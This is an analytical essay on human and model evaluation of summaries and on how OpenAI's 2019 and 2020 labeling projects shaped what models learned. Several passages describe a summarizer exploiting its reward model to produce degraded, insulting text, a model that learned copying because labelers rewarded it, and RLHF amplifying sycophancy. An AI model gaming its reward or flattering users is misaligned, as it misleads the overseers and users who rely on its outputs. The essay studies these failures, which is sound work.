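Zhang and colleagues had six annotators judge the same 100 pairs of summaries, one by GPT-3 and one by a freelancer. They matched the lengths, at about 52 and 53 words. GPT-3 tended to exceed word limits, so they asked it for 25 words to get 50. The annotators as a group preferred the two sources equally, but they agreed little with one another (alpha = 0.07). Some consistently leaned toward GPT-3 and others toward the freelancers. The tie arose partly because these opposite preferences averaged out, so six other annotators could have favored one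 source overall.

The annotators agreed better on which summary contained more facts, with an alpha of 0.32. One annotator had also written some of the summaries, largely in their own words, but preferred GPT-3's 57 percent of the time, even though those copied much longer passages from the articles.

### The claim that summarization was nearly solved

For *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) collected 50 new samples for each of five tasks and had GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one or two older models summarize them. Two graduate students per task compared every pair of summaries, including the human reference, and agreed with a kappa of 0.56. The language models beat the references in all five tasks, and Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary.

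Other annotators counted the sentences containing hallucinations, meaning claims that contradict the source or don't appear in it.

| Task | GPT-4 | Human references |
|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 8 | 13 |
| Sets of news articles | 5 | 62 |
| News summarized in another language | 16 | 15 |
| Dialogues | 5 | 15 |
| Computer code | 9 | 46 |

Most of the hallucinations in the human-written summaries came from sets of news articles and computer code. In these tasks, 73 and 89 percent of them, respectively, were claims missing from the source rather than contradictions of it. Such claims may still be true. For example, a programmer who describes what some code is for may know things that the code doesn't contain.

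The human references were also weak. Pu and colleagues took them from the same kinds of websites as the older datasets, including the Daily Mail. For summaries in another language, Google Translate translated the English references into Chinese and a student corrected them. The study showed that people preferred the models' summaries to these references, but it did not compare the models' summaries with the best that a person could write.

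### Four protocols, two opposite rankings

Liu and colleagues had crowdworkers evaluate the same summaries under four protocols. They used 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and workers who had passed the test for the team's content-unit study. In the first three protocols, workers rated summaries from 1 to 5 without seeing the article, with the article, or by similarity to the reference. In the fourth, they checked which of the reference's content units each summary conveyed.

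| Summary | Rating without the article | Rating with the article | Similarity to the reference | Units conveyed | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 26.8% | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 36.7% | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 42.9% | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 29.5% | 61.6 |
| Reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – | 54.9 |

GPT-3 ranked first under the two protocols that did not use the reference summaries and last under the two that did. Both results make sense, because GPT-3 had not learned to select the same facts as the references, and annotators didn't like the references much.

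More worryingly, showing annotators the article made little difference. All five sources ranked in the same order with and without it. In a larger test with 12 older systems, average ratings with and without the article correlated at 0.93. Liu and colleagues suspect that annotators had a general preference for certain kinds of summary, and that reading the article did little to change it. Among four annotators who had each judged about 20 examples, an annotator's ratings with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own ratings without it, but at only 0.19 with other annotators' ratings with it.

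The annotators may still have used the article, since a clear, informative summary may deserve a high rating with or without it, and the systems may have differed little in accuracy. But across the 12 systems, ratings with the article also correlated at 0.88 with average summary length. *DecipherPref* (2023) also found that people favored longer news summaries, though this was less clear for summaries of Reddit posts. Length can't fully explain the ratings, since GPT-3 scored higher than BART with summaries of equal length.

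Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on human preferences may learn to satisfy annotators' general tastes instead of summarizing the source well. Evaluations based on human preferences would then score the model higher for doing so.

### The study in which people won

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* revisited the question in 2026 with five recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. It used five collections, most of them much harder than single news articles.

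| Collection | What the models summarized | Documents judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | 300 |
| SciNews | research papers, for general readers | 300 |
| DiverseSumm | several news articles on one event | 200 |
| VISTA | recorded conference talks | 300 |
| EurLexSum | European Union laws, in 24 languages | 720 |

Three crowdworkers judged six summaries of each document, five written by models and one by a person. They saw the summaries in random order and didn't know that a person had written one. They scored each from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six for overall quality.

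The human summary ranked above a given model's in 66 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model and the collection. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT's and Claude's scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones on coherence. These gaps are modest next to the win rates, but summaries that consistently rate slightly higher can win most comparisons when ties aren't allowed.

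The researchers argue that earlier studies asked for one overall preference, which lets annotators overlook missing content when a summary is fluent. That can't fully explain the reversal, because their own win rates also come from an overall ranking. But their annotators had just scored informativeness and faithfulness separately, which may have led them to give content more weight. A preference for longer summaries can't explain the result either, since the human-written summaries were shorter than the models'.

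The human summaries were probably better than the ones in earlier studies. Editors wrote the synopses of the novels, and the summaries of laws were official. The human summary of each conference talk was the abstract of the speaker's paper. Its authors knew the research well, whereas the model had only the talk.

Source length may also matter. On SciNews, human-written summaries led on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.54 for the longest third. A study of short news articles would miss most of that difference.

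Accuracy scores also depended on what counted as evidence. The researchers ran four automatic fact-checking methods, which split each summary into claims and checked them against the source and the web. Human-written summaries scored higher on average with all four. When the methods could use only the source, human-written summaries still led on four collections, but on SciNews they scored 0.69 out of 1, below the models' average of 0.74. Writers explaining science to the public add background that isn't in the paper. Pu and colleagues would have counted that background as hallucination, while the 2026 guidelines let annotators confirm general knowledge elsewhere.

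Models might have seen the published human summaries in training, so the researchers also had 81 crowdworkers write 120 new ones without AI. With these summaries, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew slightly in every collection. On SciNews, the informativeness lead rose from 0.34 to 0.43.

The result for the novels is hard to believe. According to the instructions given to the models, a novel could exceed 100,000 Chinese characters. At 400 characters a minute, that takes over four hours to read, but the writers had two hours to read and summarize it. Their summaries still beat the models' by a wider margin than the editors' summaries did. The annotators also had to judge informativeness against these novels, and their alpha for it was 0.84, the highest in the study. Perhaps the novels' summaries differed widely in quality, which tends to raise alpha. But the annotators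 may also have skimmed, relied on how detailed a summary looked, or used AI despite the ban.

Stronger models have appeared since the researchers collected these summaries, between March and May 2026, so the result may no longer hold.

### How much the screening could explain

Five experts with doctorates, one for each collection, first scored and ranked the summaries of 20 documents in their own field. Candidate annotators then judged the same summaries. The 167 of the 787 candidates who passed had scores that correlated with the expert's at 0.65 or higher on all four qualities.

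During the main task, the researchers calculated alpha after every 20 documents and sent reminders about the standard whenever alpha fell below 0.70. They excluded annotators whose scores had a correlation below 0.60 with the others'. After these exclusions, the final alphas were between 0.70 and 0.84.

A test like this also selects annotators by taste, which can change which summaries win. Suppose 40 of 100 candidates share an expert's preference for the human summaries and 60 prefer the models'. If 16 of the first group and 5 of the second pass, the pass rate is 21 percent, as it was in the study. The human summaries now win, because the share of annotators who prefer them has risen from 40 percent of the candidates to 76 percent of those who passed. Excluding annotators who disagree with the rest would raise that share further.

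The high agreement therefore comes partly from how the annotators were selected. Zhang and colleagues also rejected candidates whose answers differed from their own, but only on questions about how many facts a summary contained. Their annotators still disagreed widely on overall preference.

Several findings suggest that screening didn't produce the whole result. The annotators didn't always favor human writing, since they preferred two of the models on coherence. The automatic fact-checking methods didn't depend on the annotators. The researchers also had the five models judge the summaries, excluding each model's judgments of its own, and the human summaries won 70 to 95 percent of those comparisons. But the models used the same definitions and scales as the annotators, so both sets of judgments could reflect a rubric that favors human summaries.

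The researchers could test the effect of screening without collecting new data, because the 620 rejected candidates also ranked the summaries in the qualification test. If they preferred the human summaries about as often as the successful candidates did, screening had little effect on which summaries won. If they preferred the models' summaries, the main result reflects the experts' taste more than the public's.

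### Judging the judges

Researchers increasingly use language models to rate summaries because models are faster and cheaper than people. They usually check the models' ratings against human ones. Mei and colleagues examined papers from EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, and found that the share using both people and models to judge the same qualities was 4 percent in 2023, 30 percent in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025. They saw no obvious improvement in how well such papers described their human evaluations.

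Dai and colleagues explain that researchers widely assume a good automatic score should mirror human judgments. An automatic judge that shares the annotators' preference for longer summaries will therefore look more accurate than one that doesn't. How accurate a score looks also depends on what the annotators were asked to rate. In Liu and colleagues' data, ROUGE's single-word score across the 12 older systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.84 with ratings of similarity to the reference, but −0.21 with ratings based on the article.

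*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* includes a large recent comparison between model and human judges. Five models judged the same summaries as the crowdworkers, covering 1,820 documents. The table gives the range across the models.

| Quality | Kendall correlation with the crowd | Pairs where the model matched the crowd majority |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.72–0.78 | 78.8–84.2% |
| Faithfulness | 0.66–0.74 | 73.4–82.5% |
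| Coherence | 0.70–0.78 | 71.5–78.3% |
| Conciseness | 0.61–0.76 | 72.2–77.6% |

Guessing would match the majority about half the time, so the models did fairly well. But their match rates are hard to reconcile with their Kendall correlations. Kimi's correlation for coherence was 0.73, which would mean agreement on about 86 percent of pairs if there were no ties, but it matched the majority on only 71.5 percent. Ties among the crowdworkers might account for the gap.

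These figures also depend on how the annotators were screened. They measure how closely a model matches people who were selected for agreeing with an expert, so a judge that shared the rejected candidates' preferences would have scored worse.

Models may also favor their own summaries. When the researchers included each model's judgments of its own summaries, the lead of human-written summaries over all five models shrank on informativeness and faithfulness. On coherence, human-written summaries went from leading GPT's by 0.02 points to trailing them by 0.13.

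Even human ratings may depend on a model. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers check summaries with help from Llama 3.1. One copy of the model generated an argument that a sentence was faithful, another generated an argument that it wasn't, and a third suggested a label based on both. The researchers showed crowdworkers both arguments because they worried that people would accept a model's verdict without question.

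The help may have worked, since two experts' labels matched the crowdworkers' 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 80.1 percent for an earlier collection, on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful sentences equal weight. But Min and colleagues used the crowdworkers' labels as the correct answers when they tested language models as judges. If Llama's arguments led the crowdworkers to overlook an error, a judge that also overlooked it would be marked correct.

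## How OpenAI's labelers rewarded copying in 2019 and were trained differently in 2020

In 2019, OpenAI trained a model on labelers' choices, and it learned to summarize mostly by copying sentences from the source. In 2020, OpenAI trained its labelers much more thoroughly, and the new models did not rely on copying. But the researchers had also changed several other things, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the better labelers.

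### Choices collected in a hurry

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each Reddit post or news article, the model wrote four summaries and a labeler picked the best. The researchers trained the main model for each kind of text on 60,000 of these choices, without using any human-written summaries.

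In an earlier version, labelers rated each summary from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently, and their standards shifted as the model's summaries changed. If many scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless labeler could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Choosing the best of four avoided these problems and let labelers compare more summaries for each source text they read.

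The researchers trained a reward model on an initial set of labelers' choices, then used it to train the summarizer while labelers judged the summarizer's latest output. They retrained the reward model 19 times along the way, because one trained only on early summaries might misjudge later ones. This seemed to help, since labelers preferred the resulting model to one trained only on choices between the original GPT-2's summaries, by 64 to 36 percent on Reddit posts and 65 to 35 percent on news.

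The labelers were freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Their short instructions defined a good summary as one that is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and a bad one as one that includes information that isn't in the text. For news, a summary was also bad if it contained a quotation that didn't appear word for word in the article. The researchers added about 100 worked examples. The instructions did not mention copying.

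Training depended on the labels arriving quickly. According to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019), OpenAI needed about 5,000 labels an hour, each within 30 minutes. Scale AI normally has several people work on each task and holds the results back until it knows more about how reliable those people are. For this project, it sent OpenAI each answer after only one person had worked on the task.

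Quality control therefore relied on hidden test questions. Scale AI gave a sample of tasks to several trusted labelers. If nearly all of them chose the same answer, the company used the task as a test and treated that answer as correct. It mixed these tests with the ordinary work and removed labelers who did badly on them.

This system could detect people who guessed, but not a preference that the trusted labelers shared. The tests also used summaries from the original GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the tests became distinguishable from the real work as training changed how the model wrote. A labeler could then have been careful only on the tests, although there is no evidence that anyone did this.

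### Beating people by copying

The researchers evaluated the models on 1,024 texts of each kind. For each text, three labelers chose between two summaries. The table shows how often the majority preferred the main model's summary.

| Main model compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
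| The imitation model, further trained on labelers' choices | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written references | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 baseline | 45% | 40% |

Labelers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written references 96 percent of the time, but the model lost to a program that copies the first three sentences of the text. Labelers also preferred that program's summaries to the references, 97 percent of the time on Reddit and 89 percent on news.

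The model had also learned to copy. When summarizing an article about a solar-powered plane stranded in China, it copied one sentence saying bad weather had grounded the plane and another saying an overnight stop had stretched to two and a half weeks. The next table uses figures from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the same project, to show the share of copied sentences in each kind of summary. It also shows how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate, meaning the source supported everything in them.

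| Summaries | Copied, Reddit | Copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation model | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation model, further trained on choices | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Main model | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Human-written references | 1% | 3% | – | – |

The main model copied selectively. On Reddit, its summaries began with the same three words as the post 28.3 percent of the time, but only 0.2 percent of the time when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". But the original GPT-2 also skipped greetings, so the model may not have learned this from the labelers.

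More labels didn't reliably produce a model that labelers liked better. In 60 percent of comparisons on Reddit posts, they preferred a model trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to noise, which is plausible because training runs varied considerably and repeating them with human labelers was expensive.

### Two explanations for the copying

The first explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. A sentence copied whole from an article is usually still true in a summary, whereas the imitation models often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly. The original GPT-2 copied occasionally, and its summaries were accurate when it did. The labelers had been told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, so their choices rewarded copying.

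This accounts for most of the model's wins over other models. On Reddit posts, 26 of its 30 summaries were accurate, compared with 11 for the next most accurate model. A careful labeler who put accuracy first would often have chosen the copied summary.

The first explanation doesn't account for why the human-written references lost so heavily if they were accurate. OpenAI's researchers disagreed with their labelers and thought the references were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. The researchers' second explanation was that labelers were taking a shortcut. Checking whether a summary copies the source is quick, so a labeler in a hurry could choose one that did.

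The researchers inferred this from the results and did not observe it directly. The best supporting evidence comes from another task in the same project, in which labelers chose the most descriptive continuation of a story. Scale AI noticed that quality had dropped and labelers were spending less time on each task. The correct answer was usually the longest option, so labelers could pass the hidden tests by always choosing it, and earn far more than by reading carefully. The company responded by adding tests in which the longest option was wrong. Labelers had a similar incentive to take shortcuts with summaries, but Scale AI describes no comparable evidence that they did.

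Labelers also had legitimate reasons to reject some of the references. Reddit posters wrote their own reference summaries, and one long post about a musician came with the seven-word summary "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The researchers trained their model to write between 55 and 75 tokens, and a conscientious labeler could easily prefer a copied passage of that length to a joke summary like this one.

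For news, the researchers kept only the first 500 tokens of each article. If a reference summary mentioned something from later in the article, a labeler who had only the shortened text would have been right to mark it as unsupported. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

The 96 and 84 percent win rates over human writers are therefore poor measures of how careless the labelers were. The lead-3 baseline's 97 percent win rate on Reddit is harder to justify. News articles usually open with the main points, but people asking for advice on Reddit often begin with their age and some background, and three sentences of that seldom make a good summary.

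### Training the labelers

For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, first made many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same task and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group.

The instructions for comparing summaries list six qualities, roughly in order of importance: whether the summary represents the post well, is clear, is accurate, serves the same purpose as the post, is concise, and matches the post's style. The instructions give no fixed rule for weighing these qualities against each other, which labelers were expected to learn from practice and feedback.

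The researchers recruited people through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling companies, Lionbridge and, again, Scale AI. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers could stay.

In the main task, labelers first wrote their "naive interpretations" of the summaries, without seeing the post. Suppose a labeler reads "Council pool close vote Tuesday" and writes that the council will vote next Tuesday. If the post says the council has already voted, the summary is ambiguous. This step probably also made copying less useful as a shortcut, since labelers had to understand both summaries before comparing either with the post.

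Labelers then read the post and recorded their choice on the 9-point confidence scale. Only one person judged most comparisons, but other labelers also judged 10 to 20 percent of each person's comparisons. The researchers used these shared comparisons to estimate each labeler's reliability, and showed labelers where they had disagreed with others.

The researchers also occasionally labeled comparisons themselves to find how confident each labeler had to be for the researchers to agree with that person 80 percent of the time. A cautious labeler might need only a mild preference, while an overconfident one might need to be almost certain. The researchers used only labels above each person's threshold to choose between reward models, but they trained on the less confident labels too, since leaving them out didn't help.

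Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher on a video call. The researchers kept good labelers throughout the project and dismissed the weakest. They also repeated one kind of comparison in most batches to check whether the group's standards were drifting, and found little change.

The 2019 project moved too fast for much of this. By the time Scale AI identified a poor labeler, some of that person's choices could already have gone into the reward model. In 2020, the researchers collected labels in large batches and trained the models between batches, which gave them time to find problems. They also paid by the hour, so labelers no longer earned more by rushing.

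### Agreement on a common scale

The two projects' agreement rates are not directly comparable because two people choosing at random would agree a quarter of the time with four summaries and half the time with two. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which puts the rates on the same scale.

For labelers and researchers judging Reddit summaries, observed agreement was 38 percent in 2019 and 77 percent in 2020:

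2019: (0.38 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.17

2020: (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54

If two people each recognize the best summary in some comparisons and guess at random in the rest, the corrected figure is the share of comparisons in which both recognized it.

The 2019 figures come from a check that Ziegler and colleagues made after collecting the data. Five labelers had answered 5 percent of the questions, and two researchers answered a sample of 100 of these. The paper's main text says that researchers and labelers agreed 46 percent of the time on Reddit summaries, but a table in the appendix shows that 46 percent was the agreement between labelers. Researchers and labelers agreed only 38 percent of the time. The 2020 figures are for pairs of summaries written by the smaller imitation model, which the researchers had labeled most often.

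| Who is compared | 2019, best of four | Corrected | 2020, better of two | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler and researcher | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two labelers | 46% | 0.28 | 69% | 0.37 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

The researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both years, which suggests the comparisons were about equally hard for them. The labelers' agreement with the researchers rose much more than sampling error can explain. The standard error of the corrected figure is about 0.07 for 2019 and 0.04 for 2020.

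In 2019, labelers agreed with one another more than with the researchers, as we would expect if they shared a different standard. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the order reversed when labelers judged how positive story continuations were. There, they agreed with the researchers 44 percent of the time and with one another 38 percent of the time. In 2020, labelers agreed with the researchers more than with one another, as we would expect if they were aiming at the researchers' standard and making separate mistakes. Combining several labelers' choices reduces such mistakes, and the combined choices matched the researchers' 84 percent of the time.

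The copying shortcut probably doesn't fully explain the low agreement in 2019. The researchers measured agreement on summaries by the original GPT-2, which copied only 4 percent of its sentences from Reddit posts, so many sets of four would have contained no copied sentence to look for. The labelers may have been careless more generally, or may have understood the task differently.

The 77 percent is also higher than the 2020 project's average. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that labelers agreed with researchers 73 percent of the time across the reward model's training data, or 0.46 after correcting for chance. Rates ranged from about 65 percent for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the best on the easiest. Researchers also agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, but that estimate has a standard error of 4 points, so the 77 percent doesn't prove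 that labelers matched researchers better than researchers matched one another.

When the researchers discussed comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95 percent, or 0.90 after correction. Discussion brings answers closer together, so labelers working alone shouldn't be expected to reach this level. But the increase suggests that most of the researchers' disagreements came from oversights or from weak preferences they were willing to give up.

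### What else changed in 2020

Better labelers were only one difference between the projects. In an online discussion of the second, *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), the AI researcher Rohin Shah listed two others, the switch to batches and a different starting model. The second project also used larger models and more carefully selected Reddit posts.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
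| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting model | GPT-2 with no training on summaries | a model trained to imitate human-written summaries |
| Label collection | continuous | large batches |
| Reddit references | some only a few words long | 24 to 48 tokens |
| Contact with labelers | through Scale AI | direct |

The starting model probably explains most of the fall in copying. In 2019, the researchers also tried starting from a model that had already learned to write summaries by imitation. After training on the 2019 labelers' choices, it copied 6 percent of its sentences when summarizing Reddit posts and 30 percent when summarizing news, compared with 71 and 98 percent for the model that started without this step.

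In the 2020 project, the training method also discouraged the model from moving far from its starting point. It subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

reward = score − β × log [P(summary, trained model) / P(summary, starting model)]

Here P is the probability a model gives the summary, and β, which was 0.05 for the main models, sets the strength of the penalty. If training made a summary 22,000 times more likely, the logarithm would be about 10 and the penalty 0.5. A summary that the starting model would almost never write, such as a long copied passage, therefore needed a much higher score to offset the penalty. The 2019 project used a similar penalty, but its main model started from a version of GPT-2 that had not yet learned to summarize.

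The 2020 models copied about as much before they were trained on labelers' choices as they did afterward. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of a summary's word pairs that also appear in the post in the same order. With training, this share fell from 48.9 to 46.0 percent for the larger model and rose from 49.0 to 53.3 percent for the smaller one. These figures can't be compared with those from 2019, which measured the share of whole sentences copied.

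The starting model can't explain what labelers preferred, though. In 2019, they chose the copying model's summaries over those of the model that started from imitation 80 percent of the time on Reddit, even though the other model scored higher on ROUGE. We need to look at the labelers' choices, rather than the models' writing, to find out whether the labelers improved.

### Signs that the labelers did improve

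In 2019, when a program simply copied the first three sentences of a Reddit post as its summary, labelers preferred that summary to the human-written one 97 percent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues report that in 2020, summaries copied this way scored poorly on Reddit posts.

In one of their examples, a 20-year-old woman with two jobs asks how to make amends after forgetting to tell one boss about her schedule at the other. The copied summary gives her age, her boss's age and how long she has had each job, but doesn't mention her mistake. It scored 7 out of 7 for accuracy and coherence but only 3 overall, compared with 6 for the human-written summary. A labeler who rewarded copying or cared only about accuracy would not have given those scores.

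The two years aren't perfectly comparable. In 2020, the references were better because the researchers had removed very short ones, the copied summary used two sentences instead of three, and the labelers rated summaries individually instead of choosing between them. But such a large reversal would be surprising if the labelers had still been looking mainly for copied text.

The 2020 labelers showed a slight preference for copied wording, but no more than the researchers who had trained them. When one summary shared more of its wording with the post than the other, labelers chose it 58 percent of the time and researchers 62 percent. Some preference for copied wording is reasonable if the alternative is an inaccurate paraphrase, as it often was in 2019.

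None of this separates the effect of the training from the effects of hourly pay, slower data collection and the dismissal of weak labelers. A direct test would have been to train only one of two groups of labelers, then use each group's choices to train a separate copy of the same model. Stiennon and colleagues don't report such a test, and it would have been expensive, since their training data alone took thousands of hours of labeling.

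Careful labelers also didn't stop models from exploiting the reward model. In one experiment, the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Labelers liked the summaries better at first, but began to like them less as training pushed the reward model's score higher, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. One summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continued with a string of complaints and insults. The reward model had learned from a limited range of summaries and gave unreliable scores to text unlike its training data.

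### When labelers preferred copied sentences again

The 2020 labelers still preferred copying in one case, when they rated summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The lead-3 baseline scored 0.69 points higher than the human-written references, and it was still slightly ahead after the correction for length.

A similar result in 2019 had helped convince OpenAI's researchers that their labelers were taking shortcuts. This time, they examined the judgments in 143 cases. Labelers had preferred the copied sentences by 3 points or more in 20 cases, and the reference by a similar margin in only 7. The researchers read the labelers' explanations for the 20 cases and found that they made sense.

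Of the 20 references, 13 left out one of the article's key points. The news sites had written these summaries as highlights for people who had already seen the headline, but the dataset didn't include headlines. Ten references contained information that wasn't in the article, so it looked invented to a labeler. At least three references must have had both faults.

One of the paper's published examples shows how a missing headline can leave a summary incomplete. The article is about a technology company that hired pole-dancing robots to attract people to an event in London. According to the reference summary, an artist created the robots for a show, using old car parts for their bodies and cameras for their heads, but the summary doesn't mention the company or the event. The labeler gave it an overall score of 3 and gave a 7 to the article's first three sentences, which explain both.

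Excluding the 20 cases would have raised the references' score relative to the baseline by about 0.5 points, most of the 0.69-point gap. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable and that using these highlights as reference summaries could be a mistake.

This casts some doubt on what OpenAI said about the 2019 labelers, who had judged references from the same collection. In 2019 the researchers called the references accurate, but a year later they found unsupported information in 10 of the 20 references that labelers had rated far below the copied sentences. Some of the 2019 labelers who chose the copied sentences over a news reference may have done so for the same good reasons. The 2020 check was limited because the researchers looked mainly at extreme cases and could see the labelers' explanations. The evidence would have been stronger if two researchers had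 judged the same summaries without those explanations.

### Training labelers to share the researchers' taste

The labelers' high agreement with the researchers was partly guaranteed, because training taught them which summaries the researchers preferred, and the researchers didn't keep people who disagreed too often. This kind of training helps when a labeler has missed a false statement, but it also teaches a labeler who gives coverage more weight than the researchers do to abandon a reasonable opinion.

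Stiennon and colleagues define their goal as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and explain that they hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. By that definition, agreement with the researchers is the right measure of a labeler's work, but it doesn't show that Reddit users would choose the same summaries.

The labelers were not representative of those users either. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, out of roughly 80 labelers, 45 percent were American, 30 percent were Filipino, and 85 percent had at least an undergraduate degree. Even a more representative group would have had limited influence on the results if the researchers had selected and trained its members the same way.

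The labelers who judged the final models in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* had apparently also supplied the training data, a related weakness that the commenter nostalgebraist pointed out in a discussion of the paper. A model trained on a group's preferences should do well when the same group judges it, even if other people would be less impressed. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous" in 2019. In 2020, the researchers also checked some of the final comparisons and agreed with the labelers 73 percent of the time. This agreement makes it less likely that the labelers used a shortcut the researchers hadn't noticed, but it can't reveal a preference that the researchers had taught the labelers to share.

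The 2019 paper also suggested reducing disagreement by asking labelers to describe a summary's problems or suggest a correction instead of choosing the best summary. Two people might disagree about which problem is worst but still recognize that both are real. Researchers could then check the labelers' work without requiring everyone to weigh the problems the same way.

OpenAI considered the researchers' judgment an acceptable standard for summaries because what makes a summary good is "fairly straightforward". For tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, it recommended hiring labelers from the groups the model would affect and giving them a say in what counts as good behavior.

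## Whether filtering or pooling labels improves a reward model

Even after training, OpenAI's 2020 labelers disagreed with one another on 28 percent of comparisons. Researchers can discard doubtful labels (filtering) or combine several people's labels for the same pair (pooling). Both can reduce random mistakes, but neither removes a preference that most labelers share.

### Random mistakes and shared preferences

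Random labeling mistakes narrow the gap between two summaries without changing their order, as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. In the earlier example, reversing 20 percent of the labels lowered the better summary's win rate from 90 to 74 percent.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tested this on Reddit summaries by reversing some labels at random before training. A language model wrote 20 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred that pick to the language model's default summary.

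| Labels reversed | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| 20% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| 40% | 69.1% | 63.3% |

Reversing a fifth of the labels lowered performance by 3 to 5 points, and reversing two fifths lowered it by 10 to 18. The original labels already contained mistakes, so the true error rates were higher.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30 percent of the labels in four collections of chatbot comparisons. Reward models trained on the altered labels kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy, and their predictions moved toward 50 percent instead of reversing. Keeping 79 percent can be close to chance, because a model that is right 70 percent of the time would keep 71 percent of its accuracy by guessing.

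A preference that all the labelers share can reverse the ranking of two summaries. Suppose careful readers would choose a paraphrased summary over a copied one 60 percent of the time, but the labelers all like copied text, which adds 1.0 to the copied summary's Bradley-Terry score. The copied summary now wins 64 percent of comparisons. Collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of that 64 percent. Taking the majority vote of three labelers makes the bias worse by raising the copied summary's win rate to 71 percent.

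Even a slight shared preference can matter once a model trains on the reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a bias that moves a preference from 50 to 53 percent, which is a difference of only 0.12 in score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can magnify such a difference. Their subject is models that agree with a user's false beliefs, but the mathematics applies to any behavior. If training fully maximizes the reward model's score minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model, then

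P(summary, trained model) is proportional to P(summary, starting model) × e^(score / β)

OpenAI set β to 0.05 in 2020. At that setting, an extra reward of 0.12 for copied summaries multiplies the odds of copying by e^2.4, or about 11. If copied and original summaries otherwise scored alike, a model that started by copying 10 percent of the time would end up copying 55 percent. Real training usually stops well short of this limit.

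Reward models can also exaggerate labelers' preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined training data in which, when only one response contained jargon, people had chosen that response 54.4 percent of the time. They then tested reward models trained on this data with pairs of responses that differed mainly in jargon. The models' choices differed from the majority choice of three people on more than half of these pairs.

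To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature lost. Average disagreement with people across five such features, including length and vagueness, fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. This method only works on biases that researchers have already identified.

### What a majority vote gains

Suppose labelers choose between two summaries, make mistakes independently, and are each right with probability p. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 72 percent of the time, as OpenAI's did, then

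p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72

which gives a p of about 0.83. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92

A researcher who is also right 83 percent of the time would agree with that majority in about 78 percent of cases (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). Stiennon and colleagues observed a rise in agreement from 72 to 77 percent. The earlier estimate of 81 percent was higher because it treated the researchers' choices as always correct.

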